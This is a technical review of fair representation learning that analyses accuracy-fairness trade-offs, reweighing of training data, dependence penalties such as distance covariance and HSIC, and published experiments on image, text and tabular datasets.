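The label-space and data-space trade-offs of Dehdashtian and colleagues separate what the oracle must lose from what the lender loses by working from the file. Plotted as curves, they divide the possible combinations of accuracy and fairness into three regions. Some are achievable with the present data, some would be achievable with extra data, and some are impossible for any method. (They also use the curves to grade existing image models.)

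Even without a fairness constraint, there is usually a gap between the curves, because the file doesn't determine the outcome. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe two situations in which a fairness constraint widens the gap. In the first, Y depends on A, so discarding information about A makes Y harder to recover. In the second, Y is independent of A, but the features entangle the two, so Y can no longer be recovered once the representation discards A. The bureau example is of the second kind.

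Their description of dependent labels is too general, however. In the example with dismissed workers, the file recorded whether an applicant had a steady job, and only people from group 1 with a steady job repaid, so Y = min(X, A). If the groups are equal in size, the highest possible accuracies are these:

| | Oracle, no fairness constraint | Oracle, with parity | File, no fairness constraint | File, with parity |
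|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau record, Y independent of A | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Job record, Y dependent on A | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Parity widens the gap between the oracle and the file from 25 percentage points to 50 for the bureau record, but eliminates it for the job record. In the second case, the oracle loses its advantage because the true outcomes reveal the group and the file does not.

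When the label is independent of the sensitive attribute, any loss comes from the file, and better data could in principle remove it. In the bureau example, if the banks that serve group 0 also reported to the bureau, the record would equal Y for everyone, and the lender could predict every repayment correctly from a fair summary. But if repayment partly depends on events after the loan, such as an illness, no file available at the time of the decision can match the oracle.

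## Does balancing the data so that the label becomes independent solve the problem?

Most of the lender examples assume that both groups repay at the same rate. Real base rates are seldom exactly equal, but an analyst can still get a label that is independent of group by assuming that the true outcomes are equally distributed and that any gap in the records is an error. The analyst can also balance the data by resampling or reweighting them until the gap disappears.

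### Assuming that the groups do not differ

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision from the measurements used as proxies for them. A university, for instance, cares about ability but sees only test scores. Under their "we're all equal" axiom, all groups have nearly the same distribution of these qualities. Under the rival axiom, "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate.

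The first axiom can be read as a factual claim or as a moral position, and the mathematics is the same either way. The factual claim is that the groups have no innate differences. The moral position is that the university should treat the groups as equal even if they differ by the time of the decision, because those differences come from things people can't control, such as the quality of the local school.

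Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, state the axiom as Y′ ⊥ A, where Y′ is the true outcome and Y is the recorded one. In criminal justice, Y′ is whether someone reoffends and Y is whether the police record it. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime. They object to any model whose predictions differ between groups by more than Y′ does. If Y′ ⊥ A, the predictions may not differ at all, which amounts to demographic parity. They argue that the same objection leads to equalised odds if the records are accurate. They consider both assumptions unlikely to be true in practice and propose intermediate ones.

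Some methods depend entirely on the axiom. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) assume that students' potential is independent of the sensitive attribute and that their grades are a biased measure of it. They then try to learn a representation that captures the potential. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some outcomes. Nobody observes Y′, so the data can't show whether the assumption holds. If the groups do differ, equalising their results discriminates against the group that would do better, as Friedler and colleagues point out.

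Even if the axiom is true, it concerns only outcomes and groups. It can't guarantee that η(X) ⊥ A.

### Reweighting the data

Balancing requires no belief about true outcomes. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call reweighing, which AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, includes. Each person in the training data gets a weight that depends only on their group and label:

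w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and group were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Suppose the lender has two groups of equal size, and 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay, so that 40% repay overall:

| | Share of the data | Share under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repays | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
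| Group 1, defaults | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Group 0, repays | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Group 0, defaults | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Each repayer from group 0 now has a weight of 2, and each repayer from group 1 has a weight of 2/3. In the weighted data, 40% of each group repays.

The lender could instead drop applicants from the data until the proportions match, but this is wasteful. Only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are repayers from group 0, so a balanced sample with the same overall repayment rate can contain at most 500 people.

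The weights must depend on group and label jointly. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which equalising only the labels fails. The two groups are equal in size, and a quarter of people have a positive label. All of those people are in group 1, as are a third of the rest. Giving the two labels equal total weight raises group 1 from half to two thirds of the weighted data, and the label still depends on the group.

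### What the weights leave alone

Write P for the original distribution and Q for the balanced one. Then

Q(x, y, a) = P(x, y, a) · w(a, y) = P(x | y, a) · P(y) · P(a).

Summing over x gives Q(y, a) = P(y) · P(a), so Y ⊥ A in the balanced data. Dividing by this gives

Q(x | y, a) = P(x | y, a).

Balancing therefore changes how many repayers and defaulters each group has, but not what their files contain. If a credit check is wrong more often for one group, it still is after balancing. If the label is independent to begin with, every weight is 1 and balancing changes nothing. Schrouff and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which X is 1 if either Y or A is 1. It is the mirror image of the credit bureau's record, and the mean scores are again 2/3 and 1/3.

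Balancing works fully if X ⊥ A given Y, because the whole file is fair once the label is independent of A. But it doesn't give the lender a better model in this case. The distribution of X and Y is still P(x | y) · P(y) after balancing, so the optimal score for each file does not change.

Balancing is more useful when the file also contains something that reveals the group. Let X = (U, V), where U is the applicant's job and V their postcode. Suppose that the job depends only on the outcome and the postcode only on the group, so that P(u, v | y, a) = P(u | y) · P(v | a). Then

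Q(u, v, y, a) = [P(u | y) · P(y)] · [P(v | a) · P(a)].

Before balancing, the postcode helps predict repayment because it reveals the group, and the groups repay at different rates. After balancing, (U, Y) is independent of (V, A), so the job alone is a fair and sufficient representation of the balanced data.

### How balancing can make things worse

In other data, balancing can destroy a fair and sufficient representation that already exists. Suppose the file records only whether an applicant has a steady job, and half of each group has one. The job affects repayment, but so does something else that differs between the groups:

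| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate with a steady job | 90% | 30% |
| Repayment rate without one | 30% | 10% |
| Repayment rate overall | 60% | 20% |
| Steady jobs before balancing | 50% | 50% |
| Steady jobs after balancing | 37.5% | 56.25% |

The base rates are the same as above, so the weights are too. Before balancing, the job is independent of the group, and the file is both fair and sufficient. Of 100 people in group 1, 50 have steady jobs. 45 of them repay and 5 default, so after weighting they count as 45 · 0.67 + 5 · 1.5 = 37.5 people. In group 0, 15 of the 50 people with steady jobs repay and 35 default, so they count as 15 · 2 + 35 · 0.75 = 56.25. Balancing has made the label independent of the group, but it has also made the file depend on the group. Because people with steady jobs still have a higher score than the rest, the score depends on the group too,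 and no representation of the balanced data is both fair and sufficient.

The damage arises because repayment depends on both the job and whatever separates the groups, so weights that depend on repayment link the two. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balanced data can differ from data in which only the unwanted link has been removed. In their simulation of such a case, the balanced label passed a test of independence from the attribute, but the features failed one they should have passed (p < 0.0001).

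Balancing the data therefore changes the effect of a fairness penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes dependence on A. With the original data, a penalty that requires R ⊥ A would let the lender keep the information about the job, but with the balanced data it would force the lender to discard some of that information.

### Experiments with balanced images and text

Schrouff and colleagues tested four causal structures. Three experiments used images of handwritten digits, where the label was whether the digit was below five and the attribute was linked to a strip of red or blue noise across the top. The fourth used Amazon reviews, where the label was whether readers found a review helpful and the attribute determined a meaningless suffix on common words. After training on balanced data, they tested each model on data like its training data and on neutral data, in which the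 unwanted associations were absent:

| Structure | Accuracy, balanced data | Accuracy, neutral data | Accuracy, worst group, neutral data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label affects the digit, attribute affects the colour | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Text affects the label, attribute affects the suffix | 57% | 58% | 40% |
| As in the first row, plus a second marker related to the label | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Colour depends on the label and the attribute together | 90% | 67% | 0% |

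Balancing succeeded in the first structure, where job and postcode are separate. Without balancing, accuracy on neutral data was 72%, and the network's internal representation revealed the colour almost perfectly. With balancing, a classifier could predict the colour from the representation no better than chance.

The reviews have the structure in which balancing creates a new association, and their results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 66% for a model trained with only the labels balanced to 57% for the balanced model, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a large loss. But some of the 66% came from exploiting the suffix, and on neutral data the first model scored 56%, slightly below the balanced one. Better evidence that balancing reduces performance is that models trained with a penalty on the original data outperformed models trained with a similar penalty on balanced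 data.

In the last row, the colour combines the label and the attribute, as the bureau's record does. The test is severe because the relation between colour and label changes in the neutral data. It shows how much a model can rely on a mixed feature after balancing, not just how unequal its predictions are within the balanced data.

The results are less clear-cut for natural photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, about half of the people not labelled male have blond hair, but only about 7% of the men do. Training a network on a balanced sample raised its accuracy at detecting blond hair in the worst group from 31% to 67% and roughly halved the violation of equalised odds. Yet a classifier could still predict perceived gender from the representation 71% of the time, down from 87%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another factor, related to both hair colour and gender,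 is responsible.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, had already found a similar failure. They trained networks to recognise objects in one set of photographs, COCO, and activities in another, imSitu. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in the photograph. The attacker saw either the true labels or the first network's outputs, and never the image. It trained and was tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gives 50%:

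| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Attacker's accuracy from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Attacker's accuracy from the network's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but much less of it from the outputs. Wang and colleagues also compared each network with a hypothetical one that is equally accurate but makes only random mistakes. By that measure, the excess leakage rose slightly after balancing, from 9.9 to 10.4 percentage points on COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 on imSitu. This comparison may overstate the excess a little, since the attacker saw the networks' detailed numerical outputs but only yes/no versions of the true labels. That objection does not apply to the leakage from the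 outputs alone, which fell only slightly on imSitu, from 76.9% to 74.8%.

Their explanation is that an analyst can balance only what someone has labelled. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network may use children as a sign of cooking. Since children also appear more often with women, the network will predict cooking more often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. The images still depend on gender given the label, and reweighting by gender and label alone cannot change that.

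Wang and colleagues then trained the networks on the balanced data with an adversary that predicted gender from an internal layer. This reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.9% on COCO and 57.5% on imSitu. It also lowered the networks' F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by about four points on each dataset.

### Weights and a penalty together

Two methods combine balancing with a penalty and do better than balancing alone. Their main goal is robustness, meaning good predictions when the association between label and attribute changes, but the same mathematics applies to fairness.

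Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, minimise

weighted prediction error + α · (distance between the two groups' representations)².

The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the groups' averages for any single function of the representation within a broad class. It uses the same weights as the prediction error.

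The method rests on three assumptions. First, the label and the attribute are correlated, but neither causes the other. Second, the label affects the input only through some part of it, X*, which the attribute does not affect and which can be recovered exactly from the input. Third, every combination of label and attribute that would occur if the two were independent must also occur in the training data, since reweighting cannot add repayers to a group that has none. Under these assumptions, X* is a fair and sufficient representation of the balanced data, so the penalty does not exclude any information that the best predictor needs.

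One of their tests used chest X-rays. Makar and colleagues removed many women without pneumonia from the training data, so that most women in them had pneumonia and most men did not. They then tested the models on similar data and on data without this association. The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it:

| Training method | Association unchanged | Association removed |
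|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough under these assumptions. In a finite sample, a few heavily weighted patients can make training erratic, and the penalty steadies it. Without the weights, the penalty reduces accuracy because it enforces independence from sex in data where pneumonia itself depends on sex. These averages come from only five runs, but the gap of 0.06 between the last two rows is several times their standard errors.

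Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, drop the assumption that X* is cleanly separate. They balance the data and then look for the most informative representation R for which the pair (R, Y) is independent of A. They call A the "nuisance", and it can be as complex as the border of an image.

In one of their examples, the features are two noisy measurements, one of Y − A and one of Y + A. Each mixes label and attribute, so balancing alone isn't enough. Adding them cancels A and leaves a noisy measurement of 2Y. But the first measurement is very noisy, so including it makes predictions less accurate. In balanced data, the sum predicts a yes/no label correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the second measurement alone. The method finds a good fair representation but can't make it sufficient.

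For their guarantee, Puli and colleagues assume that the features depend on the label and the nuisance in the same way in training and in use, that the label's overall frequency stays the same, and that every value of the nuisance can occur with every label. They also assume that one of the representations that meet their independence condition makes all the others redundant for predicting the label.

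One test of the method used X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one source and 90% of the healthy images from the other, and the test data reversed these proportions. An ordinary network was right 37% of the time, worse than guessing, while a network trained with the method was right 61% of the time. In a second test, which involved telling water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds, the method raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. A network trained on data without the misleading association reached 90%.

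Recent work on language models still relies on a separate X*. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) adopts the causal assumptions of Makar and colleagues for tasks such as predicting someone's occupation from a short biography. When the model is in use, a second language model removes the shortcut by rewriting the names and pronouns and leaving the rest unchanged. This suits shortcuts confined to particular words. But if men and women in the same occupation describe their work differently, the rewritten biography will still reveal gender.

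### A population that may not exist

A model fitted to balanced data is optimal for the balanced population. Whether that is desirable depends on why the original data were unbalanced.

Suppose 40% of each group repay in reality, but the data contain too many repayers from group 1 and too many defaulters from group 0. If a person's chance of being in the data depended only on their group and outcome, the weights recover the real population. The X-ray experiment of Makar and colleagues meets this condition because they created the imbalance themselves by removing patients. Selection usually depends on more than group and outcome. As Mitchell and colleagues note, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and it chose them by their files.

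If the imbalance comes from faulty records, balancing can backfire. Suppose that 60% of both groups truly repay, but only a third of the repayments in group 0 are recorded, so the recorded rates are 60% in group 1 and 20% in group 0. Half of group 0's recorded defaulters have then repaid. After weighting brings both recorded rates to 40%, the true repayment rate is 40% in group 1 and 40% + ½ · 60% = 70% in group 0. The weights have made the true outcome depend on the group, although it was independent before. So someone who believes that "we're all equal" has no reason to expect these weights to correct the error.

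If the difference in repayment is real, the balanced population is imaginary, and parity within it need not hold among actual applicants. Kamiran and Calders accordingly weight only their training data and evaluate their classifiers on unmodified data. Suppose that 84% of repayers and 38% of defaulters have steady jobs in both groups, so that X ⊥ A given Y, and the lender approves everyone with a steady job. The results differ between the two populations:

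| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, balanced data | 56% | 56% |
| Approved, actual applicants | 66% | 47% |
| Approved people who repay, balanced data | 60% | 60% |
| Approved people who repay, actual applicants | 77% | 36% |

Demographic parity and calibration within groups hold in the balanced data but not among the actual applicants. Equalised odds holds in both, because it depends only on the distribution of the files given outcome and group, which the weights do not change.

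## Which training methods look for such a representation, and what have they achieved?

A lender who knew the optimal score η(X) could compare its distributions in the two groups. In practice nobody knows η(X), and X may be a photograph or a page of text, so researchers train a neural network to turn X into R. Most of their methods penalize any dependence between R and A.

The exact condition limits what such a penalty can do. If η(X) ⊥ A, a network that learns to output only the score is already fair, so the penalty has nothing to remove. If η(X) depends on A, no penalty can produce a representation that is both fair and sufficient. Similarly, Jones and Glocker call a fair representation effective if it leaves out sensitive information that an unconstrained one would contain, and harmless if it contains as much information about the outcome as the input does. They prove that it can't be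 both when the test and training data have the same distribution, and they call fair representation learning futile for anyone who cares only about performance on such data.

However, their unconstrained representation keeps only what is relevant to the label. Real networks keep more, so a penalty can still remove unneeded information about A without losing information about the label. When the condition fails, a penalty can also help find a compromise between fairness and sufficiency.

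### Distance covariance

The objective L(R) of Zhou and colleagues rewards dependence of R on Y with weight α, penalises dependence of R on A with weight 1 − α, and keeps R close to a standard normal distribution. At α = 1 the penalty disappears. They measure both kinds of dependence, D(R, Y) and D(R, A), by distance covariance. Pick two people at random and measure how far apart their representations are and how far apart their outcomes are. If the two distances tend to be large together, R and Y are dependent. In symbols,

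D(U, V) = E[|U − U′| · |V − V′|] + E|U − U′| · E|V − V′| − 2 · E[|U − U′| · |V − V″|],

where (U′, V′) and (U″, V″) belong to two further people drawn independently. (Many statisticians call this the squared distance covariance.) It is zero exactly when U and V are independent, whereas ordinary covariance can be zero for dependent variables.

If A takes the values 0 and 1, and a share q of people belong to group 1, the formula reduces to

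D(R, A) = 2q²(1 − q)² · [2 · E|R₁ − R₀| − E|R₁ − R₁′| − E|R₀ − R₀′|].

R₁ and R₀ are the representations of one random person from each group, so the bracket compares distances between the groups with distances within them. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* gives a shorter formula, 2q(1 − q) · (E|R₁ − R₀| − E|R − R′|). It equals the one above when the groups are the same size, but otherwise it can be wrong and even negative.

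In the credit check example, the scores are 1 and 0 in one group and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other. The mean scores are equal, so the ordinary covariance between score and group is zero. The average distance is 0.5 between the groups, 0.5 inside group 0 and 0.2 inside group 1, which makes the bracket 0.3 and D(R, A) = 0.0375. Distance covariance therefore detects the unequal spread. Distance covariance is zero for the fair scores based on M alone, which are 0.85 and 0.15 in both groups.

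The other half of the objective works less well here. The same formula, applied to repayers and defaulters, gives D(R, Y) = 0.0865 for the full scores and 0.0858 for the scores based on M. These values differ by less than 1%, although the full scores carry 0.559 bits of information about repayment and the scores based on M only 0.390. Without the normality term, L is lower for the scores based on M unless α is above about 0.98. A lender who sets α to 0.9, expecting to favour sufficiency heavily, would still lose 30% of the information about repayment.

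### Simulations with an independent and a dependent label

Zhou and colleagues test the method with an independent label in a simulation with 50 independent, normally distributed features and 10,000 training cases. In the linear version, the log-odds of the outcome and of the attribute are

outcome: X₁ + 2X₂ − 4X₃ + 1,
attribute: X₄ + 2X₅ + X₆ − 1.

The network compresses the 50 features to eight numbers, and a logistic regression predicts Y from them. Zhou and colleagues raise α from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and average ten runs. Neither the error rate nor the parity gap changes much, and both stay close to those of an ordinary network trained without a fairness penalty. A non-linear version gives the same result.

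This simulation uses separate features for outcome and attribute, so η(X) ⊥ A by construction and the result was almost guaranteed. Even at α = 1, where there is no penalty, using X₄, X₅ or X₆ would not improve the network's predictions. A more demanding simulation would keep the label independent of the attribute but let one feature mix information about both, as the credit bureau's record does.

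A second simulation adds X₄ + 2X₅ to the log-odds of the outcome, which makes the label depend on the attribute. As α rises, the error rate now falls and the parity gap grows, until at α = 1 the results resemble those of the ordinary network. In the linear version, the unavoidable loss is moderate, because removing the component of the outcome's log-odds along the attribute's direction leaves 26 − 5²/6 = 21.8 of the original variance of 26, or 84%.

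Zhou and colleagues also prove that the trained network approaches the minimum of the objective as the amount of data grows. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + p)), where n is the number of cases, p the number of features and β a measure of how smooth the ideal representation is. With 50 features and β = 2, the exponent is −1/27, so halving the bound requires about 134 million (2²⁷) times as much data. Networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds, but the theorem guarantees little for a data set of ordinary size.

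Their largest real example is Bias-in-Bios, a collection of about 393,000 online biographies from 28 professions. The task is to predict a person's profession from their biography, after deletion of explicitly gendered words. Professions have different shares of women, so the label is not independent of gender. BERT, a language model, first turns each biography into 768 numbers, and each method then adjusts those numbers:

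| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.10% | 16.30 |
| Zhou and colleagues, α = 0.5 | 80.38% | 12.74 |
| Removing linear directions related to gender, once | 79.26% | 15.66 |
| Removing such directions repeatedly | 74.33% | 7.86 |
| Training against several adversaries | 60.15% | 6.10 |

The gap is the difference between how often the classifier correctly recognises women and men in a given profession, combined over all professions as a root mean square. The method reduces it by about a fifth and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Other methods reduce it much further but lose more accuracy. The gap measures a violation of equalised odds, while the penalty targets R ⊥ A, so these figures don't measure how close R came to being fair.

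### What a penalty of zero would guarantee

Other methods differ mainly in what they penalise. Adversarial training, which Madras and colleagues used in 2018, penalises an adversary's success at predicting A from R. If the adversary fails, a different one might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues add that maximising the adversary's error is not the same as removing information. If the adversary is always wrong about a yes/no attribute, reversing its predictions recovers the attribute.

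Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, add a distance covariance penalty to the usual prediction error. The penalty can apply to dependence between R and A overall or separately within each outcome, but their experiments use only the second version. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares similarities between people instead of distances between them. The linear method in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error* deletes the directions in feature space that matter for A instead of adding a penalty.

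| Method | What it reduces | Does zero imply R ⊥ A? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Distance covariance between R and A | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues, as tested | Distance covariance between R and A within each outcome | Yes, if the label is independent |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | HSIC between R and A | Yes, with the Gaussian similarity measure they train with |
| Adversarial training | The adversary's success | Only if no better adversary exists |
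| Linear removal | Directions that matter for A | Only if the remaining directions are independent of those |

The penalty in the second row targets R ⊥ A given Y. If Y ⊥ A as well, then R ⊥ A, by the same calculation that applied to the whole file when X ⊥ A given Y. The penalty is therefore stricter than fairness when the label is independent of A. The method in the last row fails when features are correlated. If applicants in the north are more likely to have steady jobs, a lender who deletes the postcode column still has some information about the group in the separate job column.

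*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) measures the parity gap of any later model that uses R, and aims to ensure with high confidence that all such models are fair, whatever their task. This goal is closer to what someone building a representation for unknown users needs, because in practice no penalty reaches exactly zero.

### Experiments that see the attribute

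The most useful result from Shi and colleagues for an independent label is one that they don't discuss. On the CelebA portraits, they predict four attributes such as smiling, and treat sex, black hair and pale skin in turn as sensitive. For smiling and black hair, the ordinary classifier already shows almost no disparity:

| Smiling, with black hair as the sensitive attribute | Ordinary classifier | With the penalty |
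|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Gap in true-positive rates (points) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Largest disparity across the range of scores (points) | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The penalty had almost nothing to remove, and all three figures got slightly worse. The changes in accuracy and true-positive rates were smaller than the typical variation between runs, but the change in the largest disparity was larger, so the penalty may have done slight harm. This fits the prediction that a penalty helps little when the classifier is already fair. For wavy hair and sex, by contrast, the penalty cut the gap in true-positive rates from 29.1 points to 3.5, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.1%.

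Shi and colleagues also tested whether the improvement is in the representation or only in the classifier trained with it. They froze R and trained a new classifier on it with no fairness constraint. For the biographies, the gap in true-positive rates was then 9.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the original classifier and 15.6 without the method, so most of the improvement is in R.

Shkabrii and colleagues split the components of R into a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. They assign a component to the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group. Training then reduces the HSIC between the Fair Space and A and increases it between the Sensitive Space and A, to move information about A into the Sensitive Space. On a CelebA task, the parity gap was 52.8 points without any penalty, 26.6 with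 HSIC applied to all of R, and 18.3 with the full method. Average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks people, fell from 84.5 to 80.4.

They also varied the base-rate gap while keeping everything else the same. Fairness lowered average precision by 0.9 points when the base rates differed by 5 points, and by 6.7 when they differed by 45. Extending the trend to equal base rates suggests that the drop would be very small. But this applies to the kind of data they used, and fairness could still lower precision if a set of features mixed outcome and attribute.

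Their theoretical guarantee covers only classifiers with a linear final layer, and it limits the difference between the groups' average outputs. As the credit check example showed, equal averages do not rule out large disparities at a particular cut-off. On the Adult data, the method reduced the parity gap from 19.4 points to 1.0 at the usual cut-off, but only from 36.6 to 19.8 at the worst one. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that the predicted scores cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, so small differences between runs have a large effect. They also report that a non-linear classifier can still recover the sensitive attribute from the Fair Space. The HSIC penalty evidently did not reach zero, since that would have made such recovery impossible.

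Parikh and colleagues found the same incompleteness across several methods. On five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks, none of the methods made R exactly independent of A. *FairNVT* likewise treats exact independence as generally out of reach in practice. With the best method on Parikh and colleagues' tabular data, classifiers trained to predict A scored 0.52 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. That method also lowered the score for predicting Y by 0.07 to 0.19, in data where they had deliberately widened the base-rate gap. On the X-rays, the score for predicting Y fell by only 0.01, but classifiers could still predict the patient's sex with a score of 0.62 or 0.64. The drop may therefore be small partly because information about sex was not fully removed.

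In one of their experiments, the label was close to independent of the sensitive attribute. They equalised the base rates in the training data and compared a representation trained for R ⊥ A with one trained for R ⊥ A given Y. Both had parity gaps of 0.02 or less, as the theory predicts. They then tested the same models on data with increasingly large base-rate gaps. At the largest gap, the parity gaps were 0.19 and 0.32. The second representation's violation of equalised odds stayed at 0.05 or below throughout. A representation that is fair because the label is independent can therefore stop being fair when the base rates change.

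### Methods that never see the attribute

Sometimes the data don't include the sensitive attribute, so training can't penalise dependence on it. A disentangled representation, which has a separate component for each independent factor behind the data, might still help.

Researchers usually train such a representation with a variational autoencoder. One network compresses an image into a short list of numbers with some added noise, and a second network reconstructs the image from the list. An extra penalty pushes the numbers towards independence from one another or limits how much information they can store. Training uses only images, without labels for the outcome or attribute.

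Locatello and colleagues, who used the min(Y, A) counterexample to show that an independent label is not enough, also ran the main experiment in this setting. They took 12,600 representations that earlier research had trained with six such methods on seven image datasets, most of them artificial. The factors behind the images, such as shape, size and position, are independent of one another. For each representation, they used each factor in turn as the outcome and each of the others in turn as the sensitive attribute. They trained a classifier for each outcome on 10,000 labelled examples, for a total of more than 90,000 classifiers.

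They measured unfairness by total variation. For a yes/no prediction, this is the difference between the share of positive predictions overall and the share for one value of the attribute. With more classes, it is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. They averaged it over the attribute's values and over all the prediction tasks for a representation. On five of the seven image sets, the worst representations had an average unfairness of 15% to 25% even though outcome and attribute were independent, but many others were much fairer.

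The unfairness probably has a different cause from the one in the counterexample. In four of the image sets, the factors determine the image exactly, and a clear image usually reveals the factors. The image then determines the label, so R = Y is fair and sufficient. Most of the unfairness in these sets must therefore come from information that the representation lost or from classifier errors. There may be exceptions, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and a heart does not, which would make an object's orientation harder to read for some shapes than for others.

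This also explains why accuracy and fairness went together in the experiment. In each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the base rate by at most the group's error rate. If the base rates are equal, it follows that

parity gap ≤ Err₁ + Err₀.

When the label is independent of the sensitive attribute, a very accurate classifier must have a small parity gap. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of each group has a gap of at most 10 percentage points, and a perfect classifier has none.

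Locatello and colleagues used this relationship to choose a classifier without seeing the attribute. They picked an image set, an outcome and an attribute at random, and compared the most accurate classifier with a randomly chosen one. The most accurate classifier was fairer 84.2% of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance.

They also compared unfairness with six scores for disentanglement. Higher values of five of these scores were associated with lower unfairness on all seven image sets. To check whether accuracy alone explained this, they took each representation's scores and subtracted the average scores of the five representations closest to it in accuracy. The relationship weakened but mostly remained, except for several scores on two image sets. So disentanglement seems to reduce unfairness somewhat, beyond its effect on accuracy.

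The results are correlations among a particular set of models, and Locatello and colleagues warn that other methods or settings could give different results. Calculating the disentanglement scores also requires the true factors, so someone who lacks the sensitive attribute can't use the scores to select the most disentangled representation. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that no method can identify a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Someone without the attribute could instead choose the most accurate classifier, but if the features mix outcome and attribute, as in the bureau example, that classifier can be the least fair.

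Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, took up the idea but gave the network A during training. The network produces one code for the outcome and another for the attribute. A classifier is trained to predict A from the second code, and training pushes its predictions towards equal probabilities when it is given the first. This doesn't guarantee independence, because the first code could contain A in a form that this classifier hasn't been trained to detect. Equal probabilities are also the wrong target when the groups differ in size, because the best prediction without any information about A is each group's actual share. To separate the codes further, the method centres them on directions at right angles, which Sarhan and colleagues describe as a proxy for independence.

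### How far existing models are from the best trade-off

We need an estimate of what is achievable to tell whether a method has failed or the data allow nothing better. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate both of their trade-offs, the oracle's and the one available from the images. Their method alternates between training a network to extract features and solving exactly for the final layer that best balances dependence on Y against dependence on A.

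Their results on FairFace, a set of face photographs, come closest to a test with real images and an independent label. The task is to predict sex, and the sensitive attribute is race, with seven groups:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.5% | 6.1 |
| HSIC penalty | 91.4% | 5.9 |
| Adversary with an exact solution | 93.3% | 5.8 |
| Estimated best from the images | 94.4% | 3.1 |
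| Estimated best for an oracle | 100% | 3.1 |

A perfect classifier outputs Y, so its parity gap equals the difference in base rates between the groups. The last row therefore implies that the share of women differs by only about 3 points between the racial groups, which makes sex and race nearly independent. Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on this task. Yet all three training methods had nearly twice the estimated minimum gap and were also less accurate, so the shortfall here comes from the methods rather than the data.

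Dehdashtian and colleagues then placed more than 1,000 publicly available image models on the same plots. About 900 were supervised models, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on each one's features. The other 100 or so were versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. On CelebA, where the task was detecting high cheekbones and the sensitive attribute combined sex and age, the CLIP models were far from the achievable trade-off. The best supervised models reached it, but only at the unfair end, with parity gaps above 20 points. On FairFace, models were generally fairer, and a few lay beyond the estimated limit. The researchers attribute this to training on additional data, which the estimate does not account for.

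Among the supervised models, higher accuracy went with smaller violations of equalised odds on both data sets, much as in the experiment with disentangled representations. On FairFace, however, the more accurate CLIP models were less fair. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to fairness, even when the label is nearly independent of the sensitive attribute.

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the limits using all the available images, without setting any aside for testing, so their estimates may be too high. The estimates may also be too low, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

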